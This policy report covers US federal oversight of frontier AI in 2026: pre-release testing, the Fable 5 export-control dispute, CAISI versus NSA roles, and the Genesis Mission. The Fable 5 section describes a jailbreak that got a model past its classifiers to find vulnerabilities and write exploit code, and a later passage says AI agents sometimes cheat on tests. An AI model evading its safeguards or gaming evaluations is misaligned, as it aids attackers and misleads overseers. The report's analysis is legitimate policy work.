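Critics have focused on the label. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond and no defined standard for designation, so a developer has little to argue against. These complaints about procedure are fair, although the order attaches no penalty to the label. The label would hurt a company mainly if customers or another agency acted because of it.

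Officials showed the finished framework to selected companies on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This makes some sense because officials cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already copied, but it also means the program will not check the models that the government could least control after release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear who would count as a trusted partner. At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system, according to DiMolfetta.

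### The Fable 5 episode

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, has strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Much of Fable 5's protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the model from answering when a request looks dangerous. A trick for getting around such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

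The US government had already helped Anthropic look for jailbreaks before the launch, along with Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Together they spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

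Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower one. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report within days of the launch.

Officials feared that outsiders could now access the hacking abilities Anthropic had meant to withhold. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). The White House also worried about China's access, according to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). Sacks said publicly that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

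The government said it tried persuasion first. The official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Sacks said the administration had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but it refused. Anthropic did not mention any such request in its statement that week.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license to send either model abroad or to let any foreign national use it, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. DiMolfetta reported that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5.

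Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. The letter gave no details of the danger, and the company said officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report and described the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, older model of its own. If those results are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from them.

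The company also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no frontier lab could release anything, since probably no model can resist every jailbreak. It did not object to the government having power over releases, but it wanted Congress to create that power through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Is using a model an export?

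Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment period. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic's case was the first in which the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

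Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule fits model weights fairly well, since an Anthropic engineer from France who handles the weights has received the technology itself. A customer in France only sends a prompt and gets an answer, without seeing the weights.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that the customer has received an export. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

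Commerce could reply that access lets the technology leak out, because a foreign lab can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this practice, known as distillation. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. If that risk does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

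The letter also fit poorly with the provision it cited, which concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce applied the restriction to foreigners from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses concerned it. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but he was writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", and its doubts carry more weight because it was written by people who had read the letter. A lawsuit filed on June 23 raises the same objection, but Commerce dropped the license requirement a week later, so the case may end without a ruling on it.

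### How it ended, and who had authority

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but left the limits on Fable 5 unchanged, Fortune (2026) reported. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News (2026), and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

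In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, Anthropic reported. The company made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside the testers;
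- quick notice of significant jailbreaks;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a common voluntary standard for the industry.

The company was already doing some of this. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce".

The public evidence on the technical dispute favors Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The government has not published its own analysis. Officials may have known something that the company did not, although according to The Cairo Review, secret evidence of Chinese access was unlikely to have been the main reason. The new classifier slightly supports the government's case, because if Anthropic could block the technique within about two weeks, a request to fix it was not unreasonable.

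The episode did not settle who decides whether a frontier model may stay on sale. The NSA's director had not designated any models, because the benchmark was not due until August. The order gave the Bureau of Industry and Security no role, yet the bureau administered the rules that took the models off sale. CAISI, which is in the same department as the bureau, already had a testing agreement with Anthropic. A cloud company with commercial ties to Anthropic had raised the alarm.

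There was also no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before the government should act. Officials and Anthropic looked at the same report and disagreed about what it meant, so two days or two months of warning would not have solved that problem.

The lesson for other labs is probably that a voluntary program works differently when the government also has a compulsory power, because a company that declines early testing knows Commerce can send it a letter at short notice. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and regular consultation before major launches. Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace this with a defined process and real standards. Only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protections against political favoritism. The two sides therefore disagreed more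 about how to use such a power than about whether it should exist.

### CAISI or the NSA

In spring 2026, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted the role of testing AI models before release. The Washington Post had reported that they were at odds, and the draft executive order seemed to favor the intelligence agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

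CAISI had worked with the labs for longer. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that the public never saw. According to NIST (2026), the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

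The center's weakness is its small size. NIST's public description gives no headcount, but if a technical employee costs about $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, the center's $10 million budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

The main argument for keeping testing in a civilian office is openness. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, said that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In a June letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd argued on more practical grounds that published findings help other researchers, that the labs trust CAISI's experts, and that its reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models help American businesses avoid unsafe products (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). OpenAI and others in the industry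 also pushed for a civilian office to run the testing. Another reason is CAISI's range, since it tests for biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber ones.

The NSA has the advantage of knowing more about hacking. It has one of the government's largest groups of technical cyber staff, it protects classified and military networks, and it can compare a model's abilities with undisclosed attacks. A civilian tester without that knowledge might mistake a routine trick for a new danger, or miss a real one. According to Defense One (2026), Representative Jim Himes said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools. But he was arguing for access, which the NSA could have for every model on the market even if another office decided which ones deserve a label.

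Neither office is a neutral judge. The NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and DiMolfetta reports that its work with Mythos covers Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that wants a model for its own operations has an interest in who else gets it. Under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI is the industry's main contact in government and must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

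Budd suggested letting the NSA and CAISI (now abbreviated CAISSI) work together. The current arrangement looks roughly like that, but the NSA has the stronger position because its director controls the "covered" label. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations and keeps its agreements with developers. It has also resumed publishing at least some of its work, after reports in June that officials had told it to stop. NIST lists items on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out in June and August.

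This could change again. In June the House Science Committee (2026) prepared bill text that would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST by law, making the office harder for a Commerce secretary to reshape. If CAISI shrinks instead, Horizon thinks the Energy Department's national laboratories could plausibly take on some of its work, because they have scientists, evaluation experience and secure buildings.

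### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, may decide how the work is divided. Jay Clayton leads it, and its members include Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). It is supposed to coordinate federal policy and consult groups including consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

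It has 120 days to settle the government's approach. If the count starts with the October 15 charter, the deadline is about February 12, 2027. The early steps Stan reported, such as planning the incident-reporting system, were organizational.

The task force includes Clayton, whose job includes overseeing the intelligence agencies, and Michael, who led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic. The published list, which may be incomplete, names nobody from Commerce. Kupor's inclusion suggests that hiring is part of the plan. With these members, the task force could easily move more testing toward the intelligence agencies, but it could also decide to keep classified and unclassified testing separate.

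### What an evaluator does

Evaluators have to turn vague worries into something measurable. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, they would measure uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could already do.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry test, with CAISI. The government chose the subject, experts compiled 600 questions on topics such as molecule design and chemical synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Most earlier tests used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure might produce a medicine or a poison. Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn the answers in training.

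Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. More worryingly, models often recognized that a question might have a harmful use and answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

A score like this measures what a model knows, not what a novice could do with its answers in a laboratory, where equipment and practice also matter. To measure uplift directly, evaluators would have to compare people who have the model with similar people who do not, which is slower and more expensive. CAISI has published draft guidance on uplift studies and is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

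The tests evaluators can run depend on which version of a model they have. Developers often provide CAISI with versions that have reduced or no safeguards, which let evaluators see what the model can do when it does not refuse. To test the safeguards, evaluators need the version that customers will get. An evaluator who has only the public version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Evaluators also have to check how a model got its score, since AI agents sometimes cheat on tests.

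The last part of the job is judging how much a finding matters, which is where the Fable 5 dispute stalled. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four things: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to turn it into a weapon, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first two, judging by Anthropic's account of it. It might score higher on ease, since it involved little more than asking the model to read code and fix it. With a scale like this, officials and companies could see which part they disagreed about, though they would still disagree. It would be better if someone other than a lab did the scoring.

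The June order does not make an evaluator's conclusions binding on a company. An NSA evaluator's conclusions can support a formal designation, but the designation does not stop a release. A CAISI evaluator's conclusions are advice that a developer may act on. Someone else in government decides whether to ask for a delay, and may do so based on a one-page summary.

### Working in a civilian office or an intelligence agency

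| | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Formal role | Leads unclassified evaluations; Commerce has a consulting role through NIST in designing the benchmark | Helps build the classified benchmark; its director makes the covered-model determination |
| Main subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Cyber abilities; security of classified and military networks |
| Who sees the work | Developers, other agencies and sometimes the public | Cleared officials, and developers "as appropriate" |
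| Getting in | Some work needs no clearance | Full clearance can take a year or more |

NSA staff are closer to a formal decision than CAISI staff. A good NSA analyst can shape the benchmark and so influence which models the government pays attention to for years. But few outsiders will be able to check the analyst's work, or argue for it if a superior ignores it. A CAISI evaluator has less formal power but more ways to be useful outside government, because labs can adopt a published method whatever the White House thinks of it. CAISI's influence is also less secure, as the events of June showed.

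The same difference affects later careers. Former CAISI staff can show employers their published work, and they will have dealt with most of the leading labs. Testing companies such as Scale need similar skills. People leaving the NSA usually cannot show what they did, but their experience and clearance are valuable to defense contractors and to cloud companies that run classified systems. The Washington Times (2024) reported that General Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, left the agency and joined OpenAI's board in 2024, though a former director's prospects are weak evidence of an analyst's.

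Working more closely with the labs makes it easier for staff at either office to move into industry. It also creates a conflict of interest, because an evaluator may be judging the model of a company they hope to join. Anthropic's promise to have its own staff work beside government testers will make such conflicts more common.

The Bureau of Industry and Security is also worth considering for someone who mainly wants to affect releases. It needs export lawyers and licensing officers more than people who design benchmarks, and until June 2026 its AI work was mostly about chips. In the week of the Fable 5 letter, a technical adviser who could explain Amazon's report to the letter's drafters might have had more influence than anyone running tests.

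## Building AI in national laboratories, with companies or without them

The Energy Department's national laboratories are the part of the US government best equipped to build its own AI. They have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, decades of experimental data and many scientists who write software. But most of those scientists work for contractors, and the government's main program for AI in science depends on the companies that also sell models to the Pentagon.

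### Who owns a laboratory and who works in it

Sixteen of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, including the supercomputers. Under a management and operating contract, an outside organization runs the site and employs nearly everyone who works there. For example, the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, runs Oak Ridge. The department itself runs the remaining laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

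The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, when the University of California ran Los Alamos for the Army. Many physicists did not want to become soldiers or civil servants, but they were used to working for a university. Contractors still hire outside the civil service rules and set their own pay scales, which helps them compete with technology companies for staff. If the department gives a laboratory's contract to a new operator, most of the staff stay and change employers.

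The federal side is small. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, oversees the laboratories and their more than 40,000 scientists, according to SCSP's *Episode 42*, a podcast from a technology policy think tank. McKenzie (2025) reported in *FYI science policy briefs*, after a reorganization, that Gil manages the Office of Science and four other offices. The Office of Science had $8.24 billion in 2025. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* lists $227 million of that, less than 3%, under "program direction", which pays for the office's own staff and running costs.

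Congress divides the money among broad programs such as computing and fusion. Federal program managers then choose which proposals to fund and agree with each laboratory on what it will deliver. A laboratory's director can spend a limited share of the budget on the laboratory's own ideas. A federal office at each site oversees the contractor and grades its performance every year.

Outside scientists advise on long-term plans, but they may now have less say. The department has shrunk its scientific advisory committee, and scientists doubt that the smaller group has the expertise to plan for the physical sciences, according to *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise* (Zhang, 2026). This probably leaves more of the planning to Gil and the program managers.

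### The Genesis Mission's first year

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 and put Under Secretary Darío Gil in charge. Gil had previously run IBM's research division (Nuwer, *Darío Gil*, 2026). *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community* sets a goal of doubling the productivity of American research in ten years and of the national laboratories in five. There is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity, so it will be hard to tell whether the mission has succeeded. The mission centers on a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and data sets (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2025).

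The first $320 million came in December 2025 and went largely to national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The money pays for the American Science Cloud, which will give researchers shared access to data, models and computers. According to FedScoop, it also pays for teams that turn the laboratories' old research data into material for training new models.

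In March 2026 the Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition on more than 20 challenges, including nuclear energy, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing. Small awards were to be $500,000 to $750,000 and large ones $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. In July the department announced that it had chosen 278 projects, 87 of them led by its own institutions. In October it added 12 large awards worth $159 million, at least half of them led by universities, and six small ones. That brought the first-year total to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

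The largest award is well above the advertised range. Idaho National Laboratory's Prometheus project gets $60 million over three years to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

Companies have promised far more than the competition was worth. By October, 11 of them had committed $2.4 billion, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and the other eight, including Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million. The commitments are AI tools and computing credits, not cash. Each company sets the price of its own credits, which may cost it much less to supply than the headline figure suggests. Scientists who build their work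 around free credits may also have to pay later, like the agencies that took the $1 chatbot deals.

Anthropic's place on the list shows how differently parts of the government treat the same supplier. In March the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders over Claude, and seven months later the department's science program accepted Anthropic's contribution.

In July, the White House put total federal commitments to Genesis at $5 billion, but that figure covers many agencies and is not all new money. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Department of Energy contributed a little over $250 million to the July awards.

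Gil has been especially vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers, Liu reported. The department's 2027 budget request includes $1.2 billion to support three new ones, Lux at Oak Ridge and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). The money would come from funds that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects. Argonne plans to put 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Equinox and 100,000 in Solstice. Solstice would be a serious machine for training models, but it would not put the government ahead of the companies, since Elon Musk's xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 older Nvidia chips in 2024.

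The mission also includes a new training fellowship that will support about 100 doctoral students for four years, with one placement at a laboratory or other department facility and one at a company. It could cost up to $100 million, or about $1 million per student, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). Only $20 million of that is planned for 2027, and the rest depends on Congress.

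### Scientific models and frontier models

Genesis builds specialized scientific models and applies companies' general-purpose models to research, but it does not train frontier models. Under the October awards, a team at the University of California San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times larger for training models. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a detailed simulation of its fusion device, and Lawrence Berkeley will lead work on AI that runs particle accelerators.

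A specialized model can be very useful even if it is far from the frontier. To build one, scientists collect measurements, put them in a consistent format, train the model to predict new results, and check its predictions against experiments. The laboratories' main advantage is their measurements, because companies cannot easily repeat decades of work with X-ray sources and reactors.

For general reasoning and coding, the laboratories use companies' models. In 2025, for example, OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. In such an arrangement, the laboratory holds a copy of the model, but OpenAI still decides how to train the next version. When a laboratory builds its own model, it chooses the data and the training method, and the Department of Energy has a say over release. The department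 started a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026, which may lead to more public models, but the awards so far are much too small and scattered to support a frontier training run.

### Whose money it is

Genesis has drawn heavily on money that would otherwise have paid for other research. Most of its funding comes from the department's regular annual budget, including the share that laboratory directors control, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by IFP, a science and technology think tank. Scientists complain that this leaves less money for research unrelated to AI. In April, the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) warned that about 10% of existing research budgets in the Office of Science would move to the mission.

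The $293 million competition equals about 3.5% of the office's $8.4 billion budget for 2026. But a large and growing part of that budget goes to running facilities such as particle accelerators, so the loss is a larger share of the money available for research grants.

The competition's rules also made it harder for some researchers to replace the funding they lost. Applicants had six weeks to apply, institutions could lead only a limited number of proposals, and large teams had to include a company. A physicist whose ordinary grant was about to expire might have had no use for AI and no industrial partner. "We can't abandon the rest of science," warned an anonymous observer of the department quoted by Adrian Cho in *Science*.

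*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported in November that Gil disputes that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. In December 2025, he had similarly told Congress that the work of the department's new offices for fusion and for AI and quantum computing was "complementary" to basic research, and that past investment in basic science had created the chance to build an industry. Other department officials told researchers that money moved to Genesis might return to them through later awards.

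Some evidence supports Gil. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $320 million for 217 university and industry projects in fields such as materials science and particle physics. Some Genesis awards also pay for basic science, including an MIT project on the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The critics still seem right about where the money came from. Nobody has shown how much good research went unfunded as a result, which would require comparing the Genesis projects with the ordinary proposals they displaced.

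The administration's wider budget plans threaten basic science more than Genesis does. For 2027, the administration asked Congress for $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, a 13% cut by Zhang's figures, including a 54% cut to biological and environmental research. It also wants to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. On the day of the $5 billion Genesis pledge, the White House's senior science adviser said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

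Congress may not approve the cut. The administration asked for a similar one for 2026, to $7.09 billion, but the office received about $8.4 billion. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which represents universities and other research groups, wants $9.5 billion for 2027.

### The case for a public laboratory

Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that the Genesis competition was a good thing to do but no substitute for the National Science Foundation. He now works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group that has proposed something much more ambitious. Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* argued in 2024 that the government should own data centers, organize public data, hire AI experts and train its own models. This public system would exist alongside the private labs.

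Sitaraman and Pascal make four main arguments. The first is that a government with one supplier may have to accept high prices, and a company's leaders may withhold a product because they disagree with official policy. Their example is Elon Musk's control over the Starlink satellite service in Ukraine. If officials could build a model themselves, they would have an alternative, and companies would have a reason to offer better terms.

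Their second argument is that companies neglect unprofitable work. A public team could spend years improving veterans' benefits or studying food insecurity without needing a product to sell. Their third is that a public program would be more accountable, because Congress, the courts and the press can oversee it more easily than a private one. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the government has its own record of abusive surveillance, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

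The fourth argument is about danger. Its proponents would prefer that public employees in a classified building be the first to work with any future model that could cause a catastrophe, because companies have an incentive to release such a model too soon. They also think good safety research requires public employees and independent researchers to have their own frontier models to study.

The second half of the proposal would regulate private AI firms like public utilities. Chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers would have to stay separate, much as the law once stopped railroads from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried. They would also have to serve all customers on equal terms. The purpose is to preserve enough competition that the government can still choose between contractors.

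Sitaraman and Pascal thought existing programs fell short because they relied on private infrastructure. One was a pilot that gives researchers access to computing, some of it donated by technology companies. Another was a planned Energy Department AI initiative for which the Biden administration had requested $455 million. Genesis is bigger than either, but the same objection could be made to it because it includes $2.4 billion in company tools and credits.

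### Talent and cost

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, wrote a blunt line-by-line reply. He had moved from Lawrence Berkeley to Microsoft, so he knew both the national laboratories and industry, but his employer had an interest in the outcome.

Lockwood objects most strongly to the idea that the government could hire "more affordable mission-driven staff". He argues that AI experts are expensive everywhere, and that any the government trains will soon notice what companies pay. To keep them, the government would need competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers. He thinks it doesn't reliably have any of these, and that the top researchers would have to earn more than the president.

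He objects to the cost because most of the money in AI goes into data centers and model development, not into the applications Sitaraman and Pascal describe. The government could help veterans with their claims without duplicating all of that. He also asks what would happen to a public data center when Congress fails to pass a budget. During one such lapse, he kept getting paid only because he was a contractor and his employer could cover his salary. A company would lose a lot of money if thousands of chips sat idle for weeks.

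Lockwood sees the national laboratories as evidence against the proposal. They have built leading supercomputers for decades by working with private suppliers, and he thinks absorbing those suppliers into the government would slow the laboratories down. This is a fair reading of their history, although Sitaraman and Pascal allow for contractors where the government needs them.

One of his objections looks weaker now. He doubted that a successful technology company would ever withhold a critical product over a political or policy difference. In 2026, a disagreement with Anthropic over usage terms left the Pentagon without a model that its own secretary had praised, though Anthropic did not quite withhold it, since it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A government model could have been a useful fallback if it was good enough for the work.

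### What Apertus and Falcon show about cost and quality

Two foreign governments have already paid for large general-purpose models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research center funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, built the Falcon series. Two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built Apertus. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text used to train it.

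| | Falcon 180B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2023 | September 2025 |
| Size | 180 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Training text | 3.5 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Chip time | About 7 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips | About 6 million hours on newer Nvidia GH200 chips |
| Authors of the technical paper | 14 | About 100 |
| Quality at release | Between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Close to Meta's Llama 3.1 of July 2024 on general knowledge, weaker at math and coding |

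Neither model was very expensive to train. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, a typical rental price in 2025, the main Apertus run would have cost $12 million to $18 million. This estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the supercomputer. Falcon's computing bill was probably of the same order of magnitude.

They were cheap because they were small by frontier standards. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in a training run as six times the parameters times the tokens. For Apertus:

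6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

The same rule gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon 180B. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, are around 2 × 10²⁵. Apertus therefore used about a third as much computing as a three-year-old frontier model. Estimates for the largest models of 2025 are dozens of times the Apertus figure.

Falcon came closer to the frontier. Falcon 180B came out only six months after GPT-4 went on sale and was briefly among the best models that anyone could download. The institute then turned to smaller models, and the largest in its Falcon-H1 family of May 2025 had 34 billion parameters. When Apertus appeared, it was more than a year behind Meta's free models and further behind the best commercial ones. Replacing a frontier model with the original Apertus in December 2026 would mean going back to roughly the quality of mid-2024.

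The record on talent is mixed. Switzerland found enough people because its universities already employed professors and doctoral students who wanted to do open research. The US laboratories could recruit some people in the same way. Falcon is closer to what Lockwood feared. Part of its small team came from a Paris startup, and by early 2024 three of the Falcon paper's 14 authors had founded their own company.

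Lockwood had also said he would love to see a government laboratory's supercomputer train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper. The Swiss machine, Alps, was one of the ten fastest in the world in 2025, and it completed a full training run, though for a model one-fourteenth that size. Public supercomputers can evidently complete large training runs, but nobody has shown that they can train a frontier model.

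A public model a year or two behind the frontier could be good enough for some tasks, such as summarizing documents and sorting benefit claims, and an agency could fall back on it if a supplier left. But companies already give away models of that quality, so building another would add little to the government's bargaining power. Openness is a better reason to build one. The Swiss team published its training data and methods along with the weights, which lets researchers trace a model's behavior back to its training. Most companies that release weights do not publish all of this.

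The argument about danger requires a much larger project, because public employees would be the first to encounter a dangerous system only if the government were ahead of the private labs. Safety researchers can learn a lot from an older model, but they can't use it to find out what the newest one can do. A public laboratory on the Swiss scale looks worthwhile for tens of millions of dollars a year, but it would still need access to companies' models to study the newest systems.

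### Program manager, laboratory scientist or company partner

Three kinds of staff do most of the work when laboratories and companies build AI together.

| | Federal program manager | Laboratory scientist | Company partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Energy Department | The laboratory's contractor | An AI, chip or cloud company |
| Main work | Designs competitions, arranges reviews, oversees projects | Prepares data, trains scientific models, tests results | Adapts the company's models or chips to the laboratory's needs |
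| Main decisions | What to fund and on what conditions | Methods, data and which ideas to propose | Which tools to offer and how much support to give |
| Common next jobs | Senior federal posts, laboratory management, university research offices | Universities, technology companies, federal program offices | Other technology companies, sometimes senior government posts |

Program managers have the most influence over what gets built, even though they rarely build anything themselves. One line in the Genesis rules required large teams to include a company, and it affected every large proposal. In April, Zhang reported, two federal managers were leading key parts of the mission: Hal Finkel, the acting head of the department's computing research program, who had earlier worked at Argonne, and Bindu Nair, who heads basic energy sciences. Managers like these have to follow the administration's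 priorities, and a budget cut can force them to end projects they believe in.

Laboratory scientists do the most technical work currently available in a public AI job. On the RNA or accelerator projects, they can design and train a model from scratch and then test its predictions against a real experiment. They can usually publish unclassified work, so other employers can judge it. A move to industry like Lockwood's, from Berkeley to Microsoft, is a common next step. The job's weakness is that it depends on renewals, so a scientist with a three-year award needs a program manager to keep believing in the project. In some partnerships, the scientist may also mainly prepare data for somebody else's model.

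Company partners know the most about frontier AI. An engineer from OpenAI or Nvidia may have seen the next model or chip months before the laboratory gets it, and can steer scientists toward methods that will still work when it arrives. But the engineer works for a company that wants customers and can move its best people to another account. Gil's move from IBM to under secretary shows that a career in industry can lead to a senior government job, though he was already one of the industry's senior research executives.

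The laboratories are the first place to look for work training models on public problems, while the program offices are the place for people who want to decide which problems get money. The Genesis fellowship lets doctoral students try a laboratory and a company before choosing. It doesn't place them in a federal program office, so students who might be good at that job will have to find out about it some other way.

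## Compulsory orders and government shareholdings

A government that can't build a frontier model can still give orders to companies that can, or own part of them. The main law for such orders is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. The government's recent shareholdings are in chips, steel and mining, but in summer 2026 Trump talked about extending them to AI.

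### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for missiles, baby formula and clean energy. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that both parties now use it to subsidize favored industries under an ever wider definition of national defense.

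Three of the act's seven original parts, called titles, are still in force. Title I lets the president give orders to companies. Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including the power to demand information.

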